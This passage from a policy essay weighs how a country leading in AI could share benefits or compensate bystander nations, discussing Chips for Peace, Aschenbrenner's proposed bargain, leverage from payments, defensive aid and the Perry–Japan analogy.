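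Later proposals rely more on governments. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI, share its benefits with other countries, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a harder bargain, which Amadori and colleagues quote. He argued that once it is clear America will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

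Aschenbrenner expects other countries to accept the leader's offer because they will know they can't win. But the same lead would make the offer hard to trust, because they would be giving up the chance to build their own systems in exchange for a promise the leader no longer needed to keep. An offer made while the race was still close would be more believable, though the leader might be less willing to make it then.

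Sharing can make up for lost income if the leader pays enough. The bystander that fell to 95 needs 15 to get back to 110. If the leader's income rose from 500 to 800 and the two populations are the same size, full compensation would take 5% of the leader's gain. If twenty countries of that size had each lost 15, it would take the whole gain. Current projections suggest that most countries will gain from AI, so the bill would probably be much smaller.

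A payment of 15 doesn't affect the leader's ability to black out the bystander's capital. It could even add to the leader's power, because a government that receives 15 a year and spends it on pensions has one more thing to lose by annoying the leader. If the government were entitled to the money as compensation, "drop the tax or we stop paying" would be a threat and not just a poor offer.

The leader could also compensate the bystander for the danger. In the earlier example, the expected loss from a benevolent leader's power was 0.8, and people accept extra pay for dangerous work. If the bystander freely agreed to such a payment, it would have less to complain about. But a miner who thinks the pay is too low can look for another job, whereas the bystander can't move away from the leader. It would have to negotiate the payment with the country that could harm it.

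The kind of help the leader gives therefore matters as well as the amount. The bystander can spend a lump sum on its own defences, and the leader can't cancel the payment next year. The leader also can't easily withdraw software repairs or open-weight models that run on the bystander's own computers. If the leader kept some of its chips in the bystander's territory, as Patell and Guest's proposal would allow, the bystander would have something to withhold in return. These arrangements could reduce the leader's power over the bystander, at least until the leader's weapons improved again. They would do little against a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, because it could take the chips back.

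Perry's presents to the Japanese in 1854 included a telegraph and a working miniature steam railway, but these did not make Japan safer from his warships. Japan became safer over the following decades by acquiring its own railways and warships, and in 1876 it used warships to force Korea to open its ports. A bystander with AI as good as the leader's would have less reason to fear the leader, but the bystander's weaker neighbours might have more reason to fear it. It would be safer for the leader to start by sharing what helps countries defend themselves, such as ways to protect power stations, because these cannot be used to threaten neighbours.
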